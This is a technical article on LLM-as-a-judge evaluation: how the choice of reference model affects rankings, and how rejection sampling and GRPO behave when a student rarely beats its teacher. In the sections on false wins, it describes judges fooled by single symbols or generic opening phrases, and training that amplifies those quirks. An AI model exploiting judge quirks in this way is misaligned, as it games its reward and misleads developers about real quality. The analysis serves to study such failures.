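Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Xing looked for inconsistencies of this general kind in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. These inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the models' results against each other, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, so a single scale is a reasonable approximation for models' average performance.

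The formulas also require independent verdicts. The 4,400 comparisons in the example have to come from different prompts, because a judge at temperature 0 nearly always repeats its verdict on the same pair of answers. This matters most in rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, where the candidates are two answers to one prompt and other prompts can't supply more comparisons. The judge then behaves much like one whose verdicts never vary, so comparing each answer with a reference better than both rarely or never shows which answer is better.

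Using an average win rate in the formula overstates how informative the verdicts are. The earlier student won 25% of its comparisons overall, with almost all of its wins on half the prompts. Using 25% in the formula gives a Fisher information of 0.19 per verdict. Calculating the information separately for each half and then averaging gives 0.13, nearly all of it from the half where the student equals the teacher.

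### What a run of losses can still establish

Uniform losses are good evidence that the teacher is better. If the two models were equally good and there were no ties, the student would have a 1 in 256 chance of losing eight independent comparisons in a row. After 500 straight losses, a developer could be 95% confident that the student's true win rate is below 0.6%, which puts it at least about 890 Elo points behind.

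Losing all 500 comparisons shows that a student model is far behind its teacher, but not how far. A student trailing by 1,500 Elo points and one trailing by 2,000 would both probably lose every time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry strength for either would be minus infinity, because lowering the estimate always makes losing every comparison more likely. Verhavert and colleagues describe the same problem with essays. If an essay wins or loses every comparison, its true quality remains unknown.

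Judges also tend to be most reliable when the outcome is least informative. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) examined a small set of comparisons in which a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored each answer and the higher score won, with GPT-5's labels as the correct verdicts. When one side was a deliberately unhelpful model, the judge tied two of the 20 pairs and got the other 18 right. When the two sides were copies of the same model, it tied 12 of 14. A judge's high accuracy when comparing a student with a much stronger teacher is therefore weak evidence that it can rank the student's own answers.

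Whether nearly uniform losses are a problem depends on the decision. Sood notes that a win rate directly shows whether a new model beats the current one often enough to justify adopting it. A company that wants to replace an expensive teacher with a cheap student, but only if the student's answers are at least as good, could stop testing after a few dozen straight losses. But if it were choosing which of two cheap students to keep working on, such losses by both would give it almost no help.

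## What experiments on model rankings show about the choice of reference

According to the formulas, a reference should work best when it is about as strong as the models being ranked. In a July 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on 22 real models, using each in turn as the reference for the others. Mid-ranked models made the best references, and the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, made the worst.

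### Measuring how well two rankings agree

The study scores each ranking with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same models one pair at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, exactly opposite rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings have a tau near 0. The share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten is in the wrong order. A small difference in tau can therefore mean quite a few more pairs in the wrong order. Among the 231 pairs that 22 models form, five are in the wrong order at a tau of 0.957 and 21 at 0.818.

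### Twenty-two models take turns as the reference

The prompts came from Arena-Hard v2, which has 500 difficult queries (software engineering, maths, logic puzzles) and 250 creative writing requests. Five open models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two sizes of Qwen3. Each judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

A ranking based on one reference uses only the verdicts that involve that reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues built one such ranking for each combination of reference model and judge, then compared it with the same judge's ranking from all pairs and with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena in September 2025.

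| Judge | Best reference vs all pairs | o3 vs all pairs | Best reference vs people | o3 vs people | All pairs vs people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .957 | .818 | .581 | .324 | .495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .948 | .662 | .590 | .305 | .514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .957 | .766 | .495 | .200 | .419 |
| Qwen3 235B | .965 | .801 | .505 | .295 | .429 |
| Qwen3 8B | .965 | .818 | .419 | .257 | .333 |

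o3 was the worst of the 22 references with every judge and by both standards. Tau was high for mid-ranked references and low for those near the top or bottom of the ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked open model, gave the best match to the all-pairs ranking. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the field, did almost as badly as o3, at .827.

The weak end of the curve is less consistent than the strong end. With the two GPT-OSS judges, Llama 4 Maverick was a better-than-average reference, at .922 and .905. The judges rank the models differently, so a model that one judge ranks as weak may be closer to the middle of another's ranking.

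In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, the weakest model, Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023, was the worst reference, at .600. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B reached .964. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, possibly the same one AlpacaEval uses as its reference, was second worst, at .782.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already noticed part of this pattern in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They tried each of 18 older models as the reference and found that, with most strong judges, stronger references gave rankings that agreed less with Chatbot Arena. They described a steady downward trend rather than an inverted U, perhaps because they had picked models that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena, so few were really weak. They didn't explain the trend, but they advised more caution in choosing a reference.

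### Why o3 separated so few models

When o3 was the reference, it beat every other model on roughly 500 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the other models by win rate. When Gemma 3 27B was the reference, the number of models that beat it varied widely from prompt to prompt, and on many more prompts some models beat it while others lost to it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this as the share of informative comparisons across all prompts and pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the share was 45% for o3, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 61% for o3 Mini, the highest of the 22 references. Across them, this share accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well a ranking matched the all-pairs ranking.

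Although o3 beat every other model on two-thirds of the prompts, 45% of its comparisons were still informative. This is because the judges used five levels, so a slight loss and a clear loss counted as different verdicts. Plain wins and losses could have separated only about half of the pairs on the remaining third of the prompts, or roughly 17% overall. Most of the 45% must therefore come from differences in degree.

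Keeping the five levels may not solve this. Gao and colleagues found that five-level verdicts usually gave worse rankings than a plain choice between two answers. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking (also 1 for identical rankings) was .88 for the plain choice and .66 for five levels. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the correlations were much closer, at .94 and .92. They counted a clear win as three slight ones, so a different weighting might do better.

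### How many prompts a ranking needs

A benchmark with fewer informative comparisons needs more prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a sign test to calculate how many. The test leaves out prompts on which two models received the same verdict, counts how often each model did better on the rest, and checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. The table shows how many prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the better model, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

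| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | All prompts, with o3 Mini | All prompts, with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60/40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65/35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70/30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75/25 | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard v2 has only 750 prompts, too few to detect a 55/45 split reliably with either reference. In the Bradley-Terry model, that split corresponds to a gap of about 35 Elo points between the two models being compared. A stronger reference makes it rarer for the two models to get different verdicts, but it doesn't change the odds of which one comes out ahead when they do.

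The figures for o3 also assume that the test can use all five levels. With plain wins and losses, and at most 17% of comparisons informative, detecting a 55/45 split would take at least 3,500 prompts.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs somewhat fewer prompts than the sign test because it also uses the size of each difference. In a simulation with an average reference, it needed 930 prompts to detect a small difference, while the sign test needed 1,143. Both tests needed more prompts than the benchmark contains.

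Adding prompts improves the ranking more with a typical reference than with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recomputed the rankings with samples of 50 to 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average single-reference ranking agreed with people about as well as the all-pairs ranking did once there were around 600 prompts. The ranking that used o3 as the reference still agreed with people far less well at 750 prompts.

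### Does the reference matter as much as the judge?

In this experiment, the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge, though developers usually choose the judge carefully and leave the reference at its default. Changing the judge from Qwen3 8B to GPT-OSS 120B raised the all-pairs ranking's agreement with people from .333 to .514, a difference of .18. Changing the reference made a difference of .16 to .30, depending on the judge.

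This comparison slightly exaggerates the importance of the reference, since the best and worst of 22 options are usually further apart than the best and worst of five. Standard deviations are a fairer measure, and they are between .04 and .07 across references and about .07 across judges. The reference is also much cheaper to change, because a bigger judge costs more for every comparison and a middling reference costs nothing extra.

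### When verdicts form cycles

A ranking can also depend on the reference when the judge's preferences form cycles like those described in the previous section.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair of 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Using each model in turn as the reference gave 20 rankings. Only four models held the same position in all 20. On average, two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same positions.

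Cycles on single prompts were rare when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts for three models far apart in strength, and on 8.5% for three models close together. Those figures include milder inconsistencies, such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C. Without a tie category, the rates fell to 0.25% and 2.9%. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts however far apart the models were, and position bias affected its verdicts on nearly all of them.

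Once the verdicts were averaged over all prompts, no cycles remained between models, but smaller inconsistencies did. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Opus and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%. A difference of a few points can easily swap two neighboring models in a ranking.

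Middling references came closest to the all-pairs ranking, even though cycles are most common among models of similar strength and a middling reference is close to more of the candidates than o3 is. This suggests that lost information does more harm than cycles. It isn't clear how many of the position changes among the 20 rankings came from cycles. Some probably came from chance, and some from references too strong or too weak to tell the models apart.

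Comparing every pair of models avoids dependence on any one reference. In the same study, this raised tau with Chatbot Arena from .821 to .863, after an adjustment for answer length. Pairing models much as a Swiss tournament does produced rankings that were nearly as good with fewer comparisons. In a field of 20, each model would face about five opponents instead of 19.

### How far the rankings agree with people

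Even good references give rankings that agree only moderately with human votes. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Qwen3 32B as the reference gave the ranking closest to Chatbot Arena's, but the two still disagreed on about one pair of models in five. The ranking based on o3 disagreed with Chatbot Arena's on about one pair in three.

Most of this disagreement has little to do with the reference, since the all-pairs ranking's agreement with people was only .495. Qwen3 32B's ranking agreed with people better, at .581, although it was supposed to approximate the all-pairs ranking. Part of that lead is probably luck, because it is the best of 22 results, picked afterwards.

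How well a reference performs also depends on the standard. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst reference when judged against DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking but the second-best when judged against human votes. o3 was the worst reference every time, which is strong evidence against using it. The evidence for any particular model in the middle is much weaker.

Gao and colleagues found far better agreement with people. Their ranking on Arena-Hard's prompts had a tau of .826 with Chatbot Arena when GPT-4o was the judge and an early GPT-4 was the reference. Their models ranged from Vicuna 33B to GPT-4 Turbo, and models that are far apart are easier to rank. Agreement dropped sharply when they counted only pairs within about 40 rating points of each other. With GPT-4o judging on AlpacaEval's prompts, for example, tau fell by about .25.

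In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt used questions with known answers, so they could check rankings from pairwise verdicts against each model's accuracy instead of human votes. Tau was above .79 on all five benchmarks. They didn't vary the reference, but their result suggests that judges' comparisons can recover real differences in ability. The lower agreement on Arena-Hard v2 may be partly because people on Chatbot Arena vote on different prompts and may value different things.

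### How benchmarks outgrow their references

A reference model that starts in the middle of the field falls behind as new models improve. The first version of AlpacaEval compared every model with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. GPT-4 soon won 95.3% of its comparisons, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%, which left little room to tell better models apart. AlpacaEval 2.0 switched the reference to GPT-4 Turbo.

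After the switch to GPT-4 Turbo as the reference, scores crowded near the bottom of the scale instead of the top. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reproduces a July 2024 leaderboard on which the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a win rate of 15.8% and Vicuna 13B has 5.8%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4 Turbo too. According to Klu, the official leaderboard hasn't changed since December 2024. EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0* documentation still lists GPT-4 Turbo as the reference.

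The original Arena-Hard used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as its reference. When the benchmark launched in 2024, many models were stronger than that reference and many were weaker. Li and colleagues reported that the scores clearly separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2.0. Later models moved further ahead of this reference too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists o1-mini with an average score of 0.79 out of 1.

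Arena-Hard v2 appears to use o3-mini as its reference. Its settings in NeMo Skills, NVIDIA's evaluation software, refer to that model, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists o3-mini at exactly 50, the score a reference gets against itself.

o3-mini was an excellent reference for the 22 models in the experiment, with the highest share of informative comparisons, but it is much too strong for the Llama student that won only 5.57% of its comparisons on the same benchmark. "Mediocre" describes a reference's place among the models being compared, so the right reference for frontier models would be wrong for small ones. The same problem arises in training because the student improves.

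WildBench used three references of different strengths, which makes it more likely that a model will have at least one opponent near its own level. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that extra references make rankings more accurate, but that the choice of the first reference matters more. A single reference chosen at random gave an average tau of .92 with the all-pairs ranking, while o3 gave .82. Replacing o3 with a random model therefore raised tau by .10 on average, while adding all the remaining models as references could raise it by only another .08.

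### Choosing a reference in practice

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside reference where possible. The first question in their decision tree is whether there is a natural opponent. If a team only wants to know whether its new training method beats the existing one, for example, the existing method is the right reference, as long as nobody uses the results to rank the other models.

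When there are at most three models and no natural opponent to test them against, it is better to compare every pair. Three models form three pairs, so this takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside reference.

With four or more models, the next step is to decide whether a full ranking is necessary. A paper might introduce a new method, a version that uses less compute, and an improved version. Readers mainly need to know how the new method compares with the usual baseline and how each variant compares with the new method, so the researchers can run just those comparisons and report the win rates.

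Only a full leaderboard needs an outside reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models, then running a small pilot to measure how informative the remaining models are. They also recommend publishing the share of informative comparisons with the ranking.

The pilot can be very small. In their test, they drew ten prompts and between three and 22 models at random, then estimated the share of informative comparisons for each of the 22 possible references. They repeated this 30 times for each number of models. The estimates correlated at .86 or higher with the shares from all 750 prompts, and at .91 or higher with eight or more models. The least informative references, which were the strongest and weakest models, always ranked in the bottom three.

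Testing five possible references on eight models and ten prompts would take about 400 comparisons, while a full ranking of 22 models against one reference takes about 16,500. Ten prompts are enough to reject a reference like o3 but too few to reliably pick the best of the good ones. Half of the references had shares between 58% and 61% on the full benchmark, and estimates from ten prompts could easily be off by more than those three points.

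## Rejection sampling when almost nothing beats the teacher

Rejection sampling trains the student on those of its answers that are judged better than the teacher's. If the student almost never beats the teacher, most prompts yield no training data, and many of the answers that do pass are accepted only because the judge made a mistake.

### Three ways to build the training set

For each prompt, the student writes *n* answers and the judge compares each one with the teacher's. The common versions differ in what happens next:

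- Keep every win: add each winning answer to the training set, discard the rest, and fine-tune the student on what remains.
- Keep the best of *n*: add the answer with the best verdict, even if it lost, and pick at random when several share that verdict.
- Build preference pairs: match each winning answer (the positive) with a losing answer to the same prompt (the negative). Then train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the positive more likely relative to the negative.

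If the student wins 2% of its comparisons, getting one accepted answer takes 50 samples on average. The chance of at least one win in *n* samples is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the win rate, so eight samples contain a win on only 15% of prompts. A developer with 10,000 prompts would generate and judge 80,000 answers to get 1,600 wins, spread over about 1,500 prompts. Getting a win on half of the prompts would take 35 samples per prompt, and getting one on 90% would take 114.

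Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the same chance of winning on every prompt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from maths, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

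### Why most of the wins can be false

Suppose 1% of the student's answers are better than the teacher's, and the judge errs 5% of the time in each direction. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are better, and the judge accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false wins. Only 95 of the 590 accepted answers, or 16%, are truly better.

In general, if $p$ is now the share of answers that are truly better, $\tau$ the share of those that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of the others that it wrongly accepts,

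$$\text{share of accepted answers truly better} = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

Iyengar proves that picking at random from the accepted answers to a prompt can't succeed more often than this. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't raise the expected share of passing answers that are truly better. The last column of the table shows how low the false-win rate $f$ must be for 90% of accepted answers to be truly better, if the judge still accepts 95% of true wins.

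| Student answers truly better | Accepted answers truly better, with 5% errors | False-win rate needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 68% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 83% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 10.6% |

The same judge can be good enough for one student and useless for another. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on coding problems by reinforcement learning and deliberately reversed the test results for 20% of its groups of answers. Average scores stayed within a percentage point of those from training without errors. But the model already scored 0.49 out of 1 before training. In rejection sampling, a judge that is wrong 20% of the time would keep a set that is 80% correct if half the student's answers were correct, but only 4% correct if 1% were.

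Real judges are often wrong more than 5% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If only 1% of all answers were correct, about 2% of the answers it accepted would be correct. Another model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At the same 1% rate, about 23% of the answers it accepted would be correct. When true wins are rare, avoiding false wins matters much more than catching every true one.

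If the judge's errors were independent, taking the majority of three votes would raise the 16% in the example to 58%, and taking the majority of five would raise it to 90%. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight judge models, and that majority voting can even make the accepted set worse if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

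Judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so many false wins will be answers nearly as good as the teacher's. The more harmful errors come from quirks that make the judge accept an answer regardless of its quality. *Checking the Checkers* describes single symbols and generic opening phrases that raised one judge's false acceptance rate to 80.6%. If the student occasionally uses one of these, rejection sampling will collect those answers and train the student to use it more often.

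### Which prompts survive

When a student is far behind its teacher, most of its wins come from two kinds of prompt. On trivial prompts, both answers are fine and the verdict is close to random. On the others, the teacher did badly, perhaps by misreading the question or refusing a harmless request, so the student can win with an answer that isn't good either.

If 10% of prompts are trivial and the student wins 15.5% of its comparisons on those but only 0.5% on the rest, its overall win rate is still 2%. More than three-quarters of the accepted answers come from the trivial prompts. With eight samples per prompt, 74% of the trivial prompts have at least one win, compared with 4% of the others. The student would train mostly on tasks it could already do. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a similar split between easy and hard tasks to model repeated sampling with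 an imperfect verifier.

One remedy is to sample more on hard prompts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme that gives maths problems 2, then 10, then 100 attempts as they prove harder. This balances the training set, but the extra answers are less trustworthy. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. When a problem needed only two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. The share rose to 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts, and 49% for those that needed five to eight.

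Rao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on preference pairs built this way. Two samples per problem yielded 5,246 pairs, and the trained model averaged 21.7 on five maths benchmarks. With 16 samples, there were 16,241 pairs and the average was 20.7. The difference is small, but tripling the number of pairs didn't help.

The judge's limits also affect which answers survive. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) warns that when one model checks another's solutions, it may discard correct ones that are unusual or complex.

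### When all *n* answers lose

Developers keep the best of *n* samples partly because this leaves every prompt with at least one sample. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which studies image-generating models, points out that classical rejection sampling often accepts very few samples, while best-of-*n* always keeps a fixed fraction.

But if all *n* answers lose, they are tied, and the choice among them is random. With a 2% win rate and eight samples, all eight lose on at least 85% of prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ties all four gets an average quality of 0.74 by picking at random, while a good judge would pick the first. Fine-tuning a student on a random selection of its own answers mostly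 teaches it to keep doing what it already does.

Five-level verdicts help if some answers lose only slightly, and ranking the samples against each other avoids the teacher altogether.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyze how well best-of-*n* can do when the goal is a high win rate. They bound how far its win rate can fall short of a better target model's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

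$$n\,\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how often the judge misorders two typical student answers, with a mistaken tie counting as half an error. The term $\mathcal{E}_n$ measures how much of the target's output the student is too unlikely to produce in *n* tries. Increasing *n* reduces the second term but multiplies the judge's errors in the first. With the right *n*, no other way of choosing among the student's samples does much better in the worst case.

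A teacher much stronger than the student makes $\varepsilon$ very large, even with a perfect judge. At a 2% win rate, two of the student's answers receive the same verdict 96% of the time. If one answer is better, each tie counts as half an error, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.48, compared with 0.5 for ordering the answers by coin toss. The guarantee is then worthless for any useful *n*. Sriraman and Block extend their results to win rates against a strong outside model such as GPT-4, but only if that model's answers are close enough to what the student would produce.

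They also propose choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples, so that a larger *n* doesn't make the judge's errors worse. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem from grade-school maths, where the scores of the selected answers kept rising with *n* while their accuracy peaked and then fell. One of the paper's rules for choosing *n* uses a single sample unless a larger *n* gives a statistically reliable improvement in real outcomes.

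When every student answer to a prompt loses, the prompt can still yield a preference pair, with the teacher's answer as the positive and a student answer as the negative. Training on these pairs is imitation, because the student learns to write more like the teacher and less like itself. The judge adds almost nothing, since assuming that the teacher always wins would give nearly the same pairs. Imitation can be useful, but it doesn't teach the student which of its own answers are better.

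### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research, is the best-known attempt to combine a teacher's answers with the student's own. The researchers used it to train the 7-billion-parameter model Orca-2.5. In theory, the method aims for a Nash equilibrium, here a model that no other model beats more than half the time. The practical version is repeated DPO with carefully chosen pairs.

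For each prompt, the student wrote five answers and GPT-4 Turbo supplied a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then scored all six side by side on a six-point scale. Only answers that scored 5 or 6 could be positives, and a negative had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the student wrote the positive. After each of three rounds, the improved student answered a new set of prompts.

In the first round, an average of 0.49 of the student's five answers per prompt beat the answer from the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, a win rate of about 10%. The best of the five won on only 15.9% of prompts, compared with the 40% expected if wins had fallen at random, so the wins were heavily clustered on a few prompts.

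The method still had plenty of data because it used scores. The first round produced 30,700 pairs in which the teacher beat the student, 4,200 in which the student beat the teacher, and 25,900 that compared two student answers. Too few prompts had a student win to supply all the student-only pairs, so some must have come from prompts where the student never beat the teacher. Win-or-loss verdicts against the teacher would have missed those pairs. By the third round, the student averaged 1.9 wins per prompt, and its answer beat the teacher's in 64% of the new pairs.

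Rosset and colleagues compared this with two stricter rules, using win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The student started at 7.0%. Always treating the teacher's answer as the positive raised that to 16.1%, and using only pairs in which the judge preferred the teacher raised it to 19.2%. The full method reached 25.0%, and a run with ten times as many prompts reached 34.4%. GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher, judge and opponent, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences as a judge.

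Elo-Evolve, which changes the student's opponents during training, includes a replication of the rejection sampling method. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) also rebuilds the method and tests it independently in detail, with GPT-4o as the teacher. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, so the method can help a student that starts far behind.

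In separate runs with Llama, removing the teacher's answers lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 6.9 points, and always treating them as positives lowered it by 8.7. Without the adjustment, these differences nearly disappeared. Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once, and GPT-4o was again both teacher and judge, so how much the teacher's answers help is uncertain.

Some later methods don't use a stronger teacher. Tsai and colleagues cite INPO, another method based on Nash equilibrium, which reached a length-adjusted win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It used an open preference model as the judge and no proprietary model.

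### When a strict filter is worth it

A small set of real wins could be more useful than a large set of mediocre answers. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum score gap between the two answers in a pair. A one-point minimum gave 148,764 pairs and an adjusted win rate of 36.6%, while a five-point minimum gave 1,815 pairs and a rate of 38.1%. Rosset and colleagues had earlier dropped a third of an existing set of preference pairs because the scores within each pair were too close, and the win rate rose from 9.6% to 11.6%. Neither test filtered by wins over the teacher alone, but both suggest that a clear difference in quality can make up for fewer pairs.

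Rare wins are harder to learn from because making a rare kind of answer common takes a large change in the student's behavior, and larger changes make training less stable. Rao and colleagues show that the rarer the answer is, the larger the change must be. By their measure, KL divergence, raising a kind of answer from 2% to 50% of the student's output takes about nine times as large a change as raising it from 25%.

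The judge must also rarely mistake an inferior answer for a better one. For 90% of accepted answers to be truly better, the false-win rate must be about a ninth of the true win rate. If 1% of answers are true wins, the judge can wrongly accept only about one in every thousand inferior answers. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-driven discovery, similarly concludes that as valid new results become rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall in proportion.

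Proving that a judge is this accurate would require testing it on about 3,000 inferior answers without a single false win. Having people check a random hundred of the accepted answers is less work and measures the quality of the training set directly. A target of 90% is realistic for maths or code, where a careful checker can settle most cases, but it may not be for open-ended writing, where people often disagree about which answer is better.

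## Reinforcement learning when every sample gets the same verdict

GRPO trains the student only on differences in reward among its answers to the same prompt, so a prompt on which every answer loses adds nothing to training. With eight answers per prompt and a 2% win rate, this happens on about 85% of prompts.

### One GRPO step

With groups of eight and plain wins and losses, a training step works like this:

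1. The student writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The judge compares each answer with the teacher's. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, $\mu$, from each answer's reward, $r_i$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives the answer's advantage, $A_i$.
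5. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If four of the eight answers win and four lose, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each win has an advantage of +1 and each loss has −1. If all eight lose or all eight win, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard software then sets the advantages to zero. Some versions add a tiny constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the advantages are still zero.

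The student may change a little on such a prompt, because any penalty for drifting from the KL reference policy still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 maths problems that a small Qwen model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. On these problems, the penalty dominated the update. If a student nearly always loses, the update on most prompts would only pull it back towards its starting point.

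### How often all the verdicts match

If the student wins each comparison with probability $p$, and the results are independent, the chance that all $G$ verdicts in a group are the same is

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Win rate | Unanimous groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 64 | Mixed groups of 8 with only one win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 96% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% | 93% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% | 83% |
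| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 24% | 11% | under 0.1% | 32% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 3% |

These figures assume the same win rate on every prompt. In practice, wins cluster on some prompts, as they did in Direct Nash Optimization, so the true share of groups whose samples all get the same verdict is higher.

Maths problems show the same unevenness. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The formula predicted that, with groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update because every answer was right or every answer was wrong. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula works well when each problem has its own success rate.

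Some evidence suggests that these missing updates hold training back. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 901 maths prompts through five training runs and found that hard prompts differed from easier ones mainly in producing usable updates less often. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every answer failed correlated at −0.86 with relative performance across training checkpoints. The causation could partly run the other way, since a worse model also fails more problems.

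### A single win gets the strongest push

When a weak student does get a mixed group, it usually contains one win and seven losses. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the win has an advantage of about +2.65 and each loss about −0.38. The update therefore weights the winning answer seven times as heavily as each losing one, and 2.65 times as heavily as a win in an evenly split group. In general, a lone win in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$.

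Bay and Yearick prove that a group's update equals its standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between its winning and losing answers. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a group with one win and 0.5 for an evenly split group. A group with one win therefore gets two-thirds of the weight of an evenly split one, even though it has only one example of a good answer.

This is a good way to learn from rare successes if they are real. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) goes further and deliberately increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard maths problems. Those problems have verifiable answers, so a correct result is usually more trustworthy than a judge's verdict. In the earlier example, where the student is truly better 1% of the time and the judge errs 5% of the time, 84% of the wins were false, so most of the largest advantages in the batch would reward the judge's mistakes.

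Reinforcement learning can also compound those mistakes. A quirk that the judge wrongly favors becomes more common with each update, whereas a single round of rejection sampling produces only one training set.

False wins also make the training data look more useful than it is. That student would get unanimous verdicts on 92% of prompts with a perfect judge, but on only 61% with the judge that errs 5% of the time. In most of the additional mixed groups, every win is false. A developer who tracks only the share of mixed groups could therefore mistake a noisy judge for a better reference.

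*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A lone win then has an advantage of 0.875 and each loss has −0.125, so the update still pushes the win seven times as hard as each loss. The group's weight falls to 44% of an evenly split group's, which limits the damage from a false win but also slows learning from a real one.

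### When a length penalty takes over

Developers often combine the verdict with other rewards, such as a small penalty for length. If every sample in a group gets the same verdict, the verdict cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. Only the length penalty then varies between samples, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up its small differences until they affect training as much as differences in the verdict normally would.

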